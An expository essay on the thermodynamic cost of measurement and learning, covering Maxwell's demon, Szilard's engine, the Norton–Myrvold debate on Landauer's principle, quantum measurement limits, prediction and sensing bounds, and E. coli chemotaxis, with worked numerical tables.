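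How often the keel tips the wrong way depends on how far the pistons move. Suppose the keel can tip left or right and has no built-in bias. The molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the space open to it, so the odds that the keel tips the correct way equal the ratio of the volumes open to the molecule in the two positions. If tipping changes that volume by 10 per cent, the keel tips correctly only 52 per cent of the time. To tip correctly 95 per cent of the time, it needs pistons that leave the molecule 19 times as much volume in one position as in the other. The rocking therefore rules out only keels whose pistons move too little. Lowering the pistons slowly over a longer distance need not create entropy in the gas or the keel, so the remaining difficulty is the mechanism that lowers them.

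Bennett's magnetic copier has the same difficulty. Moving its magnet a distance d in time t loses γd²/t of energy to drag, where γ is the drag coefficient. Going more slowly reduces this loss but gives thermal motion longer to push the magnet off course. According to Einstein's theory of Brownian motion, an object with this drag wanders a typical distance of √(2kTt/γ) in time t. Comparing this with the length of the journey gives

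(distance wandered / d)² = 2kT / (energy lost to drag)

If the copier loses 20 kT, the magnet's random motion is about a third of the distance it has to travel. At 2 kT the random motion equals that distance, and at 0.1 kT it is more than four times as large. Bennett's copier can approach zero loss only if something else keeps the magnet on schedule, which the operator does in Bennett's description. Norton makes a similar objection to a device of Landauer's that moves charges towards and away from a pair of wells, because moving the charges reliably also creates entropy.

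### One long step or a million short ones

Bennett's Brownian computer is the hardest case for Norton, because it uses thermal motion instead of resisting it. The computation ends when the machine falls into an energy trap. Norton replies that the machine's wandering before it reaches the trap is equivalent to the free expansion of a gas, which gives off no heat but is still irreversible. He thinks Bennett missed this by tracking energy instead of entropy.

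The size of this entropy depends on how the machine advances. Suppose a computation has a million steps and its user wants a 95 per cent chance that it is complete:

| How the machine advances | Entropy created | Jumps between states |
|---|---|---|
| It completes each step before starting the next | 17 million k | about 1 million |
| It drifts, with 11 jumps forward for every 10 back | 95,000k | about 21 million |
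| It wanders freely until it falls into a trap | 17k | about a trillion |

The top figure is so high because each step must be very reliable. For all million steps to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each one must fail less than about once in 19 million tries, which takes 16.8k of entropy per step. In the bottom row, spreading through a million states creates k ln 1,000,000, or 13.8k, of entropy, and a trap deep enough to hold the machine 95 per cent of the time adds another 3k.

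The Brownian computer is not thermodynamically reversible, as Norton says, because the total entropy it creates never reaches zero and grows with the length of the computation. But Bennett is right that the entropy per step can be made as small as anyone likes, and here it is 17 millionths of k. Norton accepts much of this when he describes the Brownian computer as reducing the whole computation to "one long, slow step". His minimum applies to each stage that has to finish before another can begin, and one stage can include any number of logical operations.

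Norton's derivation also allows many parts to move together, with a single measure of their progress, so one motion can include any number of bits. If one carriage moves a thousand soft magnets past a thousand data magnets, the relation between wandering and drag applies to the carriage as a whole. A total loss of 20 kT, or 0.02 kT per bit, keeps the wandering to a third of the journey.

The accuracy of each copy depends on how strongly the data magnet biases it towards the correct state when the barrier returns. An energy difference of 7 kT between the correct and incorrect states gives about one error in a thousand, and a slow process need not dissipate this energy.

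Thermal noise alone therefore can't rule out every demon. A demon that ran a thousand of Szilard's engines from one mechanism could gain up to 693 kT per cycle, and might use only a few tens of kT to complete each stage. It would still fail, because resetting a thousand random bits gives off at least 693 kT of heat. Norton's separate argument against such a demon uses Liouville's theorem and doesn't depend on noise.

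### Who holds the field steady?

Myrvold (2020) argues in *Shakin' All Over* that fluctuations, however large, don't prevent a process from being arbitrarily close to reversible. If a memory is in contact with a heat bath and the forces on it change slowly compared with the time it takes to settle, the probabilities of its states stay close to their equilibrium values. The memory keeps fluctuating, and the heat in any one run may be far from the average. But the average heat approaches T times the change in entropy, and the demon's gains and losses are also averages.

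Myrvold's example is a charged particle in a box with an electric field along its length. To make the particle 99.9 per cent likely to be in the left half, the operator raises the field until the particle's energy changes by 6.9 kT between the middle of the box and the wall. Norton's formula gives 6.9k for the same reliability, because both figures come from odds of 999:1. But in Myrvold's example the operator recovers most of the work by inserting a partition and then slowly turning the field down, so the whole procedure uses only 0.685 kT on average. That is the least work that can reduce a random bit to one with a 0.1 per cent chance of error.

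The operator also has to control the field. Myrvold argues that random variations in the field do no harm as long as they are independent of the particle, because the particle responds as it would to a steady field of average strength. This argument seems incomplete, since a randomly varying field also gives the particle energy. More importantly, Myrvold's calculation leaves out whatever produces the field.

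Myrvold and Norton agree in a joint note, *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* (2023), that their results are compatible for this reason. Norton includes the thermal behaviour of every part, while Myrvold sets aside the entropy created by the systems that do the driving. For example, Myrvold allows the temperature of a bath to rise slowly. Norton points out that the heat must come from something warmer, by enough to stop fluctuations from sending it back. They add any entropy from the drivers to the entropy that Landauer's principle requires in the memory and its bath.

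This division matters for Landauer's principle. Suppose that moving a memory from one state to another and back always created at least 3k of entropy within the memory and its bath. An erasure that created 3k from either starting state would satisfy Myrvold's condition for erasure, since the two exponentials would add up to 0.1, well under the limit of 1. The principle would still be true, but it would no longer show that merging two states creates any extra entropy. Myrvold acknowledges this.

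The feedback-trap experiment by Jun and colleagues counts against such a minimum, since handling the particle slowly without erasing anything took only about 0.05 kT. It does not test Norton's minimum for the complete apparatus, because that figure excludes the energy used by the controls.

### A quantum molecule in Szilard's engine

Szilard treated his molecule as a ball that is always on one side of the partition or the other. In *Maxwell's Demon, Szilard's Engine and Quantum Measurements* (1984), Zurek replaced the ball with a quantum particle in a box. He was responding to Jauch and Baron's objection that inserting the partition already compresses the gas. If they were right, the gas would be able to do work before anyone measured anything.

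A quantum particle in a box has a series of possible energies, and at temperature T it has some probability of being at each. Slowly inserting a partition shifts these energies so that they form close pairs. Each pair belongs to two waves that both extend over the two halves of the box. From the shifted energies, Zurek calculated how much the free energy changes when the partition goes in. For a box of length L and a partition of thickness d, the increase is

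kT ln[L/(L − d)]

If the partition takes up a hundredth of the box, this is 0.01 kT. Measuring whether the particle is on the left or the right then raises the gas's free energy by kT ln 2, which is the work the engine can extract. So inserting the partition does not prepare the gas to do work, and Jauch and Baron's objection fails.

Zurek then treated the demon as a quantum system too, with one state for "left", another for "right" and a definite "ready" state in which it starts. The entropy changes are the same as for a classical demon. The demon's entropy rises by k ln 2, but the mutual information offsets this rise, so the joint entropy stays the same. The demon can undo the measurement until the engine has used the record.

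Resetting the demon then passes k ln 2 of entropy to an outside system. Zurek describes this as confirming Szilard's view that measurement raises the entropy of the measuring apparatus, but he agrees with Bennett that the reset is the ultimate reason the demon's cycle releases entropy to its surroundings. These views are consistent because the apparatus's entropy can rise without total entropy rising.

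### Does the uncertainty principle charge for the partition?

Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the partition. Under the uncertainty principle, the more narrowly a particle's position is spread, the more widely its momentum must be. Kastner models the molecule as a single smooth wave about as long as the box. Inserting the partition halves the spread in position, so the spread in momentum doubles. Kastner identifies the molecule's thermodynamic entropy with k times the Shannon entropy of its momentum, which for a bell-shaped distribution is

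S = (k/2) ln(2πeσ²)

where σ is the spread in momentum. Doubling σ raises S by k ln 2. Kastner concludes that inserting the partition is itself the measurement, and that it creates this entropy whether or not anyone finds out where the molecule is.

The argument depends on a particular view of quantum uncertainty. Kastner holds that the molecule has no definite position, known or unknown, before the partition goes in, and that the partition physically forces it to one side. In Zurek's calculation, the partition does not have to force the molecule to one side. He notes that the state after insertion fits almost equally well with a molecule on a definite but unknown side and with one spread over both. The free energy is the same under either description.

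A larger problem is that a single smooth wave is a poor model of a warm molecule. For a nitrogen molecule in a one-centimetre box at 300 kelvin, the momentum spread in Kastner's model is about 5 × 10⁻³³ kilogram metres per second. The molecule's thermal momentum is more than two billion times as large. Doubling the spread therefore makes no noticeable difference to the thermal momentum, which fits Zurek's finding that inserting the partition barely changes the free energy.

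Kastner anticipates the objection that entropy also depends on position, and replies that the physicist Rudolf Clausius originally defined changes in entropy as heat divided by temperature, which doesn't involve position. But Kastner also accepts the standard result that a gas's entropy rises by Nk ln 2 when it expands freely to twice its volume. In Kastner's model, a molecule with more room has a narrower spread of momentum, so its entropy should fall. Kastner needs the standard definition to claim that confining the molecule reduces its entropy, and the momentum definition to claim that something compensates for the reduction.

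Kastner has a different argument against Maxwell's original demon, which sorts molecules by speed. The argument is that measuring a molecule's speed makes its position too uncertain for the demon to get it through the door. However, Kastner's formula for the largest allowable door gives a width of about 2 picometres for nitrogen at 300 kelvin, less than a hundredth of the molecule's width. The uncertainty principle restricts the demon much less if the door is wide enough for a molecule. The demon can know a nitrogen molecule's momentum to within a tenth of its typical thermal value while the position is uncertain by only 0.02 nanometres, well under a tenth of the molecule's width.

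Kastner also cites an experiment by the physicist Mark Raizen, in which a beam of light sorts atoms. Each time an atom scatters a photon, the photon leaves the orderly beam in an uncertain direction, which raises the beam's entropy. Kastner takes this as evidence that measuring creates entropy and erasing does not. But the orderly beam is the blank memory and the scattered photons are the record, so the beam's entropy should rise on Bennett's account as well as on Kastner's. To distinguish the two accounts, an experimenter would have to test whether total entropy rises even when nobody discards the photons and they stay correlated with the atoms.

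Finally, Kastner suggests that the k ln 2 agrees with Norton's formula. But the formula gives no fixed amount, and creating k ln 2 of entropy would leave a one in three chance that the partition's insertion is undone. The uncertainty principle restricts what a demon can know, but Kastner has not shown that it sets a minimum entropy for measuring.

### No pointer starts out perfectly blank

Quantum mechanics rules out a free measurement, because of temperature more than uncertainty. In *Quantum measurement and the first law of thermodynamics*, Jacobs (2012) considers a measuring device in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings. A system in equilibrium already has the highest entropy possible for its average energy, so it can't gain the entropy of a record without also gaining energy. Jacobs shows that this energy is at least as large as the work the record makes available. Preparing the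 device's memory in advance avoids this requirement, but the preparation takes just as much work. Measurement would take no energy only with a bath at absolute zero, which is unattainable.

The preparation is easy to follow in a memory with two states, 0 and 1, that start with equal energy. To blank the memory to 0, the device slowly raises the energy of state 1. The bath still sometimes kicks the memory into state 1, but less often as the gap grows:

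| Energy gap | Chance that the memory is in state 1 | Mean work to open the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 kT | 10% | 0.588 kT |
| 4.6 kT | 1% | 0.683 kT |
| 13.8 kT | one in a million | 0.693 kT |

The chance of error never reaches zero, however large the gap. In 2020, Yelena Guryanova, Nicolai Friis and Marcus Huber proved more generally that a perfect projective measurement, the ideal measurement of quantum textbooks, would need unlimited resources. The measuring device's pointer would have to start in a pure state, a single quantum state known with certainty. A pointer at any temperature above absolute zero has some chance of being in each of its states. The laws of motion can redistribute these probabilities but can't make any of them zero, so the pointer will sometimes disagree with the system.

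The need for unlimited resources rules out perfect measurement in principle, but a learner that accepts one error in a million still gets almost all of the information. In the two-state memory, the gap has to grow without limit to eliminate errors entirely, but each tenfold reduction in errors adds only about 2.3 kT to it, and the mean work never exceeds kT ln 2.

Jacobs acknowledges that preparing the memory is the same operation that others call erasure, and that doing it before or after the measurement makes no difference to the complete cycle. Jacobs's minimum therefore should not be added to Landauer's. Jacobs's point is that the measuring device supplies the energy this operation requires.

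*Impact of Information on Quantum Heat Engines* (Bassman Oftelie and Campisi, 2025) models a quantum engine in which measuring and erasing are a single operation, because the demon writes each result directly over the last one. The paper calls erasing and "imprinting" two sides of the same coin.

Their engine also shows how a quantum measurement can waste memory in a way that a classical one does not. Suppose a demon knows that a particle's spin points up, and measures whether it points left or right. Each result has a probability of one half, so the record contains a full bit, and clearing it later takes up to kT ln 2 of work. But the demon has only exchanged one known state for another. In Bassman Oftelie and Campisi's model, the entropy of the results is always at least as large as the reduction in the engine's own entropy. Some engines run more efficiently when the demon makes a less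 detailed measurement.

### Reading a quantum clock

Present instruments use far more energy than any of these minimums. In 2025, Vivek Wadhia and colleagues measured the entropy created by a tiny clock and by the device that read it, and found that reading the clock created far more entropy than running it. The clock was a pair of quantum dots, small regions of a semiconductor that can each hold single electrons. Each electron that tunnelled through counted as a tick, and a nearby charge sensor turned the ticks into an electrical signal large enough to record.

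The physicists suggested that this amplification is the most fundamental source of the entropy that a clock must create to keep time at the quantum scale. Some entropy does seem unavoidable if each tick has to leave a record that thermal noise won't reverse. But the experiment measured how much entropy particular sensors created, and did not establish the least a sensor could create. By Norton's formula, 25k of entropy would be enough to complete a step with odds of 72 billion to one. If a sensor creates far more than this per tick, most of that entropy is due to its design and not to a limit on learning the time.

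## What does it cost to keep learning about a changing environment?

In Szilard's engine, the partition keeps the molecule on one side until the demon has used its record. But most of what an agent needs to know about keeps changing. An agent that tracks a changing signal has to keep overwriting its memory, and overwriting a record that no longer matches anything in the environment is an irreversible measurement. The minimum energy this takes depends on how quickly the records go out of date.

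### Memory of a signal that has moved on

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, calculated this cost for any system that responds to a changing signal without affecting the signal in return. Let x_t be the signal at step t, and s_t the state of the system, which serves as its memory. Each step has two parts. First the signal jumps from x_t to x_(t+1) while the memory stays as it was. The jump changes the energy of the memory's state, so it does work on the memory. Then the memory relaxes towards a state that suits the new signal and exchanges heat with the bath. In the first part, the average work dissipated is

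W_diss = kT [I(s_t; x_t) − I(s_t; x_(t+1))]

The first term in the brackets is the information the memory holds about the present signal, and the second is the information it holds about the next one. Still and colleagues call the difference "nostalgia".

The proof uses the fact that the memory's state doesn't change when the signal jumps. All the energy the memory gains during the jump is therefore work. But after the jump, someone who knows the current signal is less certain of the memory's state, so the free energy rises by less than the work done. The difference is kT times the rise in uncertainty, and that rise equals the fall in mutual information between the signal and the memory.

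Suppose the signal has two values and the memory has two states. The state that matches the signal is lower in energy by 2.2 kT, so a memory that has relaxed is wrong one time in ten and holds 0.368 nats about the signal. The table shows what happens if the signal flips with a fixed probability at each step and the memory then has time to relax fully. Information is in nats and energy is in units of kT:

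| Chance of a flip | Information about the present signal | Information about the next signal | Dissipated as the signal changes | Total dissipated per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.368 | 0.351 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| 10% | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.146 | 0.176 |
| 50% | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.879 |
| 100% | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 | 1.758 |

Suppose an animal in a pond has two of these memories. One records whether it is day or night, which changes in 1 per cent of steps. The other records whether a ripple is passing overhead, which is random at every step. Together they dissipate 0.897 kT per step. Without the ripple memory, the animal would dissipate 0.018 kT per step, about a fiftieth as much, and would predict the next step just as well.

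The total in the last column is larger than the nostalgia because the memory also dissipates energy while it relaxes. In the 50 per cent row, the memory behaves exactly like Granger and Kantz's quick instrument. Of its 0.879 kT, 0.368 kT is closely related to the heat in Landauer's principle, since it comes from overwriting a record that no longer matches the world. The other 0.511 kT is due to speed. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found in simple models that nostalgia accounts for all the dissipation when the driving is quasi-static, meaning slow enough for the system to keep up. The 1 per cent row comes close to this.

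The last row shows that zero nostalgia does not guarantee low dissipation. When the signal flips at every step, the memory's state predicts the next signal well, because the next signal will usually be the opposite one. The nostalgia is zero, yet this memory dissipates the most, because nothing in it acts on the prediction. Still and colleagues conclude that any system with a memory must be predictive to reach the highest energy efficiency, but this example shows that being predictive is not sufficient.

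They also use the result to tighten Landauer's limit for a memory that is reset while following a signal. The heat released must be at least kT times the sum of the information erased and the total nostalgia.

An agent can still benefit from remembering the past. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) compares sensors that respond immediately with sensors that use energy to retain earlier values of the signal. Responding quickly gives the most information about the present. But if the signal oscillates, as a sine wave does, its recent values help to show where it is heading, and a sensor that dissipates energy can predict better than one that doesn't. Such a sensor can even hold more information about the future than about the present.

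### Seeing only part of what matters

An agent may also store details that were never useful, even when they are fresh. Still (2017), in *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations*, considers an engine whose observer sees a quantity x, stores a record z, and needs to know a different quantity y to extract work. At a single temperature, the work lost in each cycle is at least

kT [I(x; z) − I(y; z)]

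The minimum loss per cycle is kT times the irrelevant information in the record, such as the unused detail when a demon records which eighth of the cylinder contains the molecule but its engine uses only halves. A badly chosen record can also leave out what matters. If the observer records which third contains the molecule, one time in three it is the middle third, which the partition cuts in half, so the record doesn't show which side is empty. Making this record takes at least kT ln 3 (1.099 kT) of work, and the engine yields an average of two thirds of kT ln 2 (0.462 kT), so the observer loses at least 0.637 kT per cycle.

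This observer could have avoided the loss by recording halves instead of thirds, but observers with limited senses don't always have that choice. Still and Daimer (2021), in *Partially Observable Szilárd Engines*, insert the partition at an angle and let the observer see only the molecule's position along the cylinder. Near the middle, that position doesn't determine which side of the partition the molecule is on. Daimer and Still (2023), in *The physical observer in a Szilárd engine with uncertainty*, simplify this to a partition shaped so that the position determines the side near the ends but gives no information about it in a middle region. If the middle region takes up a fraction w of the cylinder, an observer can get at most (1 − w) ln 2 of usable information.

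In both papers, the best memories are partly random. To see why, let the middle region be a third of the cylinder, and compare three ways of recording the position:

| What the memory records | Information stored (nats) | Usable information (nats) | Least work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, middle or right third | 1.099 | 0.462 | 0.637 kT |
| Left or right half | 0.693 | 0.243 | 0.451 kT |
| Left or right, by coin toss in the middle third | 0.462 | 0.243 | 0.220 kT |

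The coin toss cuts the loss by 50% compared with recording which half the molecule was in, and it doesn't reduce the usable information. A memory that records the half stores which side of the midpoint the molecule was on even in the middle third, where this information is useless. The coin toss replaces it with noise. As in Sagawa and Ueda's inequalities, noise in a record reduces the minimum work needed to make it.

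Recording which third the molecule is in gives the most usable information, but also wastes the most. An observer has to store the fact that the molecule was in the middle in order to know when its other readings are reliable, and that fact yields no work by itself. With this partition, the observer can avoid all waste only by remembering nothing. Still recognises that energy efficiency therefore can't be an agent's only aim. She lets the observer make its record at a lower temperature than the one at which the engine extracts work, which allows a net gain and so gives the observer a reason to learn. Choosing the record that maximises this gain leads to the information bottleneck, a method already used in machine learning to compress data while keeping what is relevant to a chosen question.

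### How fast a sensor learns

Many sensors have no separate steps of measuring and resetting. They change state at random moments, and so does the environment. Barato, Hartich and Seifert (2014), in *Efficiency of cellular information processing*, define a learning rate for this situation. It is the rate at which the sensor's own changes of state increase its mutual information with the environment. In a steady state, changes in the environment destroy information at the same rate, so the total stays constant. If the sensor has no effect on the environment, then

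0 ≤ learning rate ≤ entropy production of the sensor

with information in nats and entropy in units of k. The ratio of the two is the sensor's efficiency. The two-state memory has a discrete version of the same quantity. With a 10 per cent chance of a flip, it learns 0.146 nats per step while producing 0.176k of entropy, so it is 83 per cent efficient. With a 50 per cent chance, it learns more per step, but its efficiency is only 42 per cent. Su, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical bound of the efficiency of learning*, derive a stricter upper limit, which keeps the efficiency below 1 whenever a sensor in a steady state gives off entropy at a finite rate.

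*What we learn from the learning rate* (Brittain, Jones and Ouldridge, 2017) points out that the name "learning rate" is somewhat misleading. A sensor that already matches a constant signal has a learning rate of zero, however much information it holds about that signal. In a steady state, the learning rate measures how quickly the sensor must replace information that has gone out of date, so it is another form of nostalgia. For the simplest sensors, the learning rate rises and falls with the mutual information, but the paper gives an example in which the design with the highest learning rate is apparently not the best sensor. The inequality is sound, but it bounds the dissipation needed to keep information up to date, not the dissipation needed to hold it.

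The agent's own energy supply also doesn't have to drive the entropy production. Barato and colleagues model a cell-surface receptor that binds molecules from the surrounding water. The receptor tends to pick up a molecule when the concentration outside is high and release it when the concentration is low. Each molecule moved from the high concentration to the low one in this way releases free energy, which is 2.2 kT if the concentrations differ by a factor of nine. The environment supplies this free energy, so the receptor learns without the cell using any fuel.

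### Learning a rule

Learning often means extracting a rule from examples to handle new cases. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, began with the easier task of memorising. Their model neuron receives signals from N other neurons, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, and fires or stays silent depending on the sum. Each input in a fixed set has a randomly chosen label that gives the correct response. The weights fluctuate thermally, while a "learning force" pushes them towards values that produce the correct responses. Goldt and Seifert proved that the neuron's information about the labels, summed over all the inputs, can't exceed the total entropy produced by the weights.

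For one weight and one input, the heat depends on how quickly the learning force reaches full strength. Applying a force of strength 3, in the model's units, all at once gives off 4.5 kT. Increasing the force steadily over ten times the weight's relaxation time gives off 0.81 kT, and increasing it over a hundred times the relaxation time gives off 0.09 kT. The neuron can learn at most 0.693 nats about the label in any of these cases, so nearly all the heat in the first case comes from applying the force so quickly.

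Random labels say nothing about inputs the neuron hasn't seen. In *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (Goldt and Seifert, 2017), the labels instead come from a "teacher", a second neuron with fixed weights that the first has to infer. If ε is the chance that the student gives the wrong answer to a new input, ignoring noise in its response, it has learned

I = ln 2 + ε ln ε + (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

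With either one weight or a very large number of them, the information a student learns can't exceed the entropy produced per weight. A student that gets one in ten new cases wrong has learned 0.368 nats. If it has a thousand weights, it must have produced at least about 368k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

Actual learning algorithms produce much more entropy. In a large network, each example pushes a given weight in the right direction only slightly more often than in the wrong one. The weights never settle, and they keep giving off heat after the student has stopped improving. Goldt and Seifert therefore derived a sharper bound that leaves out the heat needed to maintain this steady state. Even by that standard, the three algorithms they tested were at most about 20 per cent efficient. At best, the information each weight holds about the teacher's corresponding weight equals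 half the entropy counted, and only about 40 per cent of that information shows up in the student's answers. The bound applies to any algorithm that fits their model of thermally jittering weights, but the 20 per cent figure is for these three algorithms with a constant learning rate.

### Counting molecules

Living cells have to learn about their surroundings with noisy parts and a limited supply of fuel. The first limit on how well they can do it had nothing to do with energy. In 1977, Howard Berg and Edward Purcell considered a cell that estimates the concentration of a chemical from how much of the time a receptor is occupied. Molecules arrive at random, so the estimate is uncertain. If N molecules bind during the measurement, the error δc in the concentration c satisfies

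(δc/c)² = 2/N

A cell needs 200 binding events to estimate a concentration with an error of 10 per cent, and 20,000 for an error of 1 per cent. Mehta and Schwab (2012) note in *The Energetic Costs of Cellular Computation* that the cell could use half as many events by timing only the intervals when the receptor is empty. How long a molecule stays bound doesn't depend on the concentration, so including it only adds noise.

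Berg and Purcell left out the chemistry a cell needs to do the averaging. Mehta and Schwab modelled a simple version, similar to the two-component networks common in bacteria. An occupied receptor activates proteins inside the cell by attaching a phosphate group to them, which an empty receptor rarely does. The proteins lose their phosphate at a steady rate, so the number of active ones serves as a fading memory of how often the receptor has been occupied.

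This network can learn only if it uses energy. Its energy use is zero only when occupied and empty receptors activate proteins equally fast, and then the number of active proteins does not depend on the concentration. If the proteins lose their phosphate more slowly, the network uses less power, but each measurement takes longer, uses more energy in total, and is more accurate.

Mehta and Schwab connect this to Landauer's principle, since the memory fades as the proteins lose their phosphate. But they calculated the entropy production of a particular chemical cycle with particular reaction rates. Their result shows that this network needs fuel to learn, but not that it uses the least fuel possible or that all sensing needs fuel. The receptor in Barato and colleagues' model senses without fuel.

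The number of proteins also limits the cell's accuracy. If the receptor is occupied half the time and 25 proteins are active on average, random variation in their number causes an error of at least 40 per cent in the estimated concentration, however long the cell measures. With 100 active proteins, the error is at least 20 per cent.

In 2014, Christopher Govern and Pieter Rein ten Wolde extended this idea to the resources a cell needs to sense its environment. Receptors and time determine how many independent observations the cell can make, readout molecules determine how many it can store, and energy determines how reliably it can store them. More of one can't make up for a shortage of another, so a cell that wastes nothing has just enough of each.

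They also found, as Brittain and colleagues summarise it, that readout molecules must use free energy to form long-lasting memories of a receptor's state, which is the same process as a measurement by Maxwell's demon. Brittain and colleagues' own model has two joined molecules in equilibrium. Each has two states, and matching states are lower in energy by 3.5 kT. The pair share 0.56 nats of information indefinitely without using free energy. But each molecule influences the other equally, so neither is really a sensor of the other, and neither keeps a record of the other's earlier states.

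### How close does *E. coli* come to the limits?

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles that point it in a new direction. When the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, it tumbles less often, so it gradually moves towards the source. The change it has to detect is small. In a gradient where the concentration rises by about 10 per cent per millimetre, the concentration around the cell changes by roughly 0.1 per cent per second during a typical run. At a concentration of one micromolar, about 120,000 molecules reach the cell's sensor each second. Random variation in that number is about 0.3 per cent, so even a cell that counted the molecules perfectly would often be unable to tell whether it was swimming the right way.

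In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues measured how much the cell learns. They exposed cells to small, sudden changes in concentration and used fluorescent proteins to follow the activity of the enzyme that carries the signal from the receptors. They combined these measurements with the paths of swimming cells and found that a cell in a shallow gradient gets only about 0.01 bits per second, far less than the one bit per run it would need to know whether it was heading up the gradient. They also derived the highest speed at which a cell could climb with that much information, and found that real cells reach about 66 per cent of it.

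So *E. coli* uses its information well, but it doesn't get much. Biologists long suspected that the random arrival of molecules was the reason, and Bialek and Setayeshgar wrote in *Physical limits to biochemical signaling* that the resulting noise directly limits the bacterium's navigation. The same laboratories tested this in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024). They compared how much an ideal cell could learn from the arriving molecules with what the enzyme's activity encodes. In shallow gradients, real cells get at most about 1.4 per cent of the ideal amount. In the steepest gradient they considered, the share rises to about 10 per cent, mainly because the ideal cell gains less from a steeper gradient than the real one does.

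The cell loses most of the information to slow, random fluctuations in the enzyme's activity, which are much larger than the noise from arriving molecules. In the 2021 formula, a cell's top climbing speed grows with the square root of the information it has. A cell that lost nothing could therefore climb a shallow gradient about eight times as fast as one with 1.4 per cent of the ideal amount, if both used their information equally well.

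Landauer's limit is much further away than this. Measuring and erasing 0.01 bits per second takes at least 0.007 kT per second. One molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases about 20 kT, according to Still and colleagues, so it could supply this minimum for 48 minutes. If the cell captured all the information that the arriving molecules carry, one ATP molecule would still last about 40 seconds. The minimum energy needed to measure and erase information is therefore not what stops *E. coli* from learning more.

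The cell's chemistry uses far more energy. After each change in concentration, the receptors adapt by gaining or losing methyl groups, which keeps them sensitive over a wide range of concentrations. In Barato and colleagues' model of this process, the cell uses fuel at nearly the same rate however often the environment changes, so in a slowly changing environment it dissipates much more than it learns. The cell needs this fuel to stay ready for a change, even when there is nothing new to learn.

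*E. coli* does better when judged by how well it adapts on a given energy budget. Goldt and Seifert, citing a 2012 study by Ganhui Lan and colleagues, describe the bacterium as near-perfect by this standard. Accurate adaptation takes energy because the cell has to hold its receptors away from equilibrium. A cell can adapt efficiently and still use far more energy than the information it gains requires.

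The nostalgia formula and the learning-rate bound also assume that the sensor doesn't affect the signal, which isn't true of a swimming bacterium. In a fixed gradient, the concentration around the cell changes only because the cell moves, so its own behaviour produces the signal it has to track. Mattingly and colleagues therefore counted only the information that flows from the signal to the cell. By comparing real cells with the ideal cell, they identified noise inside the cell as the bottleneck, but it's still unclear why evolution hasn't reduced that noise. Using more fuel, more proteins or more time to respond might each reduce it, but a cell has other uses for all three.

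## What do the limits imply about what an agent can know?

In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if blind faith were a reliable way to find things out, someone could build a Maxwell's demon that had blind faith about the speed of each molecule, and it would turn warm water into electricity and ice cubes. The second law rules this out, so he concludes that one system can't gain mutual information about another without both interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work.

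Yudkowsky's argument assumes the second law. Earman and Norton would object to that assumption in a defence of the law, but Yudkowsky is asking what the law implies about beliefs, so their objection doesn't apply. However, the need for interaction doesn't come from the second law, and the need for work applies only over a complete cycle.

### Why an agent has to interact

Suppose the demon starts with a blank memory that, by pure faith and without looking, always changes to match the half of the cylinder holding Szilard's molecule. The entropies would change exactly as they do in an ordinary measurement, and the total would not fall. Like a demon that looked, this one could turn heat into work until its blank memory ran out. To break the second law, it would also need a way to blank its memory without giving off heat.

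Condition (a) is necessary even if (b) already protects the second law. Ebtekar and Hutter (2024) point out in *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* that the second law alone allows two systems to become correlated without interacting, as long as their separate entropies rise enough. For example, two coins in separate sealed boxes might both start as heads and later show either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The entropy of each coin, and of the pair, would rise from 0 to 1 bit, and the coins would then share 1 bit of mutual information.

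The data-processing inequality rules this out. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

To prove it, split the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Here I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows Y. It is zero because Z depends on X only through Y. The last term can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y).

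A gauge that is right nine times in ten provides 0.53 bits of information about which half of the cylinder holds the molecule. If someone copying its reading into a notebook makes a mistake one time in ten, the notebook is right 82 per cent of the time and provides only 0.32 bits, which no analysis of the notebook alone can increase.

This is a theorem about probability and doesn't involve heat or energy. It would hold even if information and thermodynamics had no foundational connection, as Norton argues in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*.

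The interaction can be indirect. If someone tears a banknote in two and posts the halves to two friends, each friend can tell which half the other has, even if they have never met. In Ebtekar and Hutter's models, any two correlated things either influence one another or share an earlier cause. An astronomer can learn about the early universe from light that reached a telescope, and everyone else can learn about it from the astronomer.

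### Why the work can come later

Condition (b) applies to any agent that reuses its memory, because measuring and erasing a record together take at least kTI of work. A single measurement into a suitable blank memory need not take any work. Yudkowsky calls the question of whether measuring or erasing takes the work "just a matter of words and perspective". That is fair over a complete cycle, but an agent with plenty of blank memory can learn now and do the work later or never.

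Yudkowsky added, in a reply to readers of the essay, that even a memory that is never erased has to start in a prepared state and can be used only once. Condition (b) would therefore be more accurate if it said learning uses up low entropy, either as blank memory or as the free energy needed to blank it. He also wrote that such a memory still produces entropy, because nobody can reach absolute zero. This doesn't follow, because although an imperfectly blank memory makes the record less reliable, a slow measurement can still be one-to-one and create no entropy.

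### Beliefs that seem to come free

The limits rule out a reliable method of guessing, but an agent can still hold a true belief by luck. A lottery player who believes she will win, and does, has a true belief without having observed anything. Mutual information measures how closely beliefs follow the facts over many cases, not whether one belief is true. A player who is always confident of winning is just as confident when she loses, so her belief has no mutual information with the outcome.

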